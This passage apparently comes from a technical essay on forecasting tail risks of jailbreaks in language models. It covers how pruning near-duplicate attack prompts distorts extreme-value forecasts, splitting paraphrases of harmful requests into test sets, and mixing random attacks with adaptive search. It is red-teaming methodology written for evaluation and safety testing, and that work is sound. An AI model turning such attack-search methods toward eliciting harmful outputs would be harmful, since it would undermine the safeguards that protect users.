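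Two papers from 2026 build on this research. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* uses the Gumbel-tail method and fine-tunes models to make their risk of extreme failures easier to forecast. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies extreme value theory to 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each. Its researchers randomly put 30% of the paraphrases in a test set and used them to forecast the risk from the other 70%. With a split like this, almost every request has paraphrases in both sets, so the experiment supports forecasts about new wordings of familiar requests but is much weaker evidence about new requests.

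### How pruning changes the forecast

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Pruning breaks this assumption even if the attacker's original prompts match real use exactly. For example, if 1,000 test prompts fall into 200 families and one strong family has 100 members, that family makes up 10% of the prompts. If the tester keeps one prompt per family, it makes up only 0.5% of the pruned set. In a deployment with 10,000 prompts in the same mix as the original test prompts, the tester would then expect 50 from that family, but there would be about 1,000.

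Pruning can also cause the opposite error. A strong prompt with no near-duplicates makes up 0.1% of the original set but 0.5% after pruning, so the forecast would treat such prompts as five times as common as they are. Pruning may also remove the strongest member of a family, which lowers the scores that the method fits. The tester could weight each remaining prompt by the size of its family, but that assumes all prompts in a family are equally effective.

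Keeping every near-duplicate doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. If an attacker keeps using one trick, the ten highest scores may all come from a single family, and the forecast then provides little information about other families. The test set needs to contain each kind of prompt about as often as real users or attackers would send it. Jones and colleagues note that their method doesn't cover attackers who change their prompts in response to the model.

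One form of pruning is compatible with the forecast. Measuring an elicitation probability can take hundreds of responses per prompt, but the method uses only the ten highest scores. Jones and colleagues suggest that a tester could stop sampling a prompt once its early results make a top-ten score unlikely. The prompt still counts towards the size of the test set, so stopping early doesn't change its family's share of the set.

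For the other estimates, a tester can set aside part of the budget for attacks drawn at random from a fixed attacker, with no similarity filter and no learning from earlier results. WildTeaming's random combinations of requests and tactics are close to such a sample. The rest of the budget can go to an adaptive, pruned search, as long as the tester excludes that search's successes from the estimates.

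When the target rarely fails, the reserved sample needs many queries to give a precise estimate. If 4% of attacks succeed, 500 reserved queries produce about 20 successes, and Robbins's bound then allows a typical error of up to 22 percentage points. If nearly all 20 are of different kinds, the search clearly has many kinds left to find. But if they fall into a few familiar kinds, the sample is too small to rule out a rare one.
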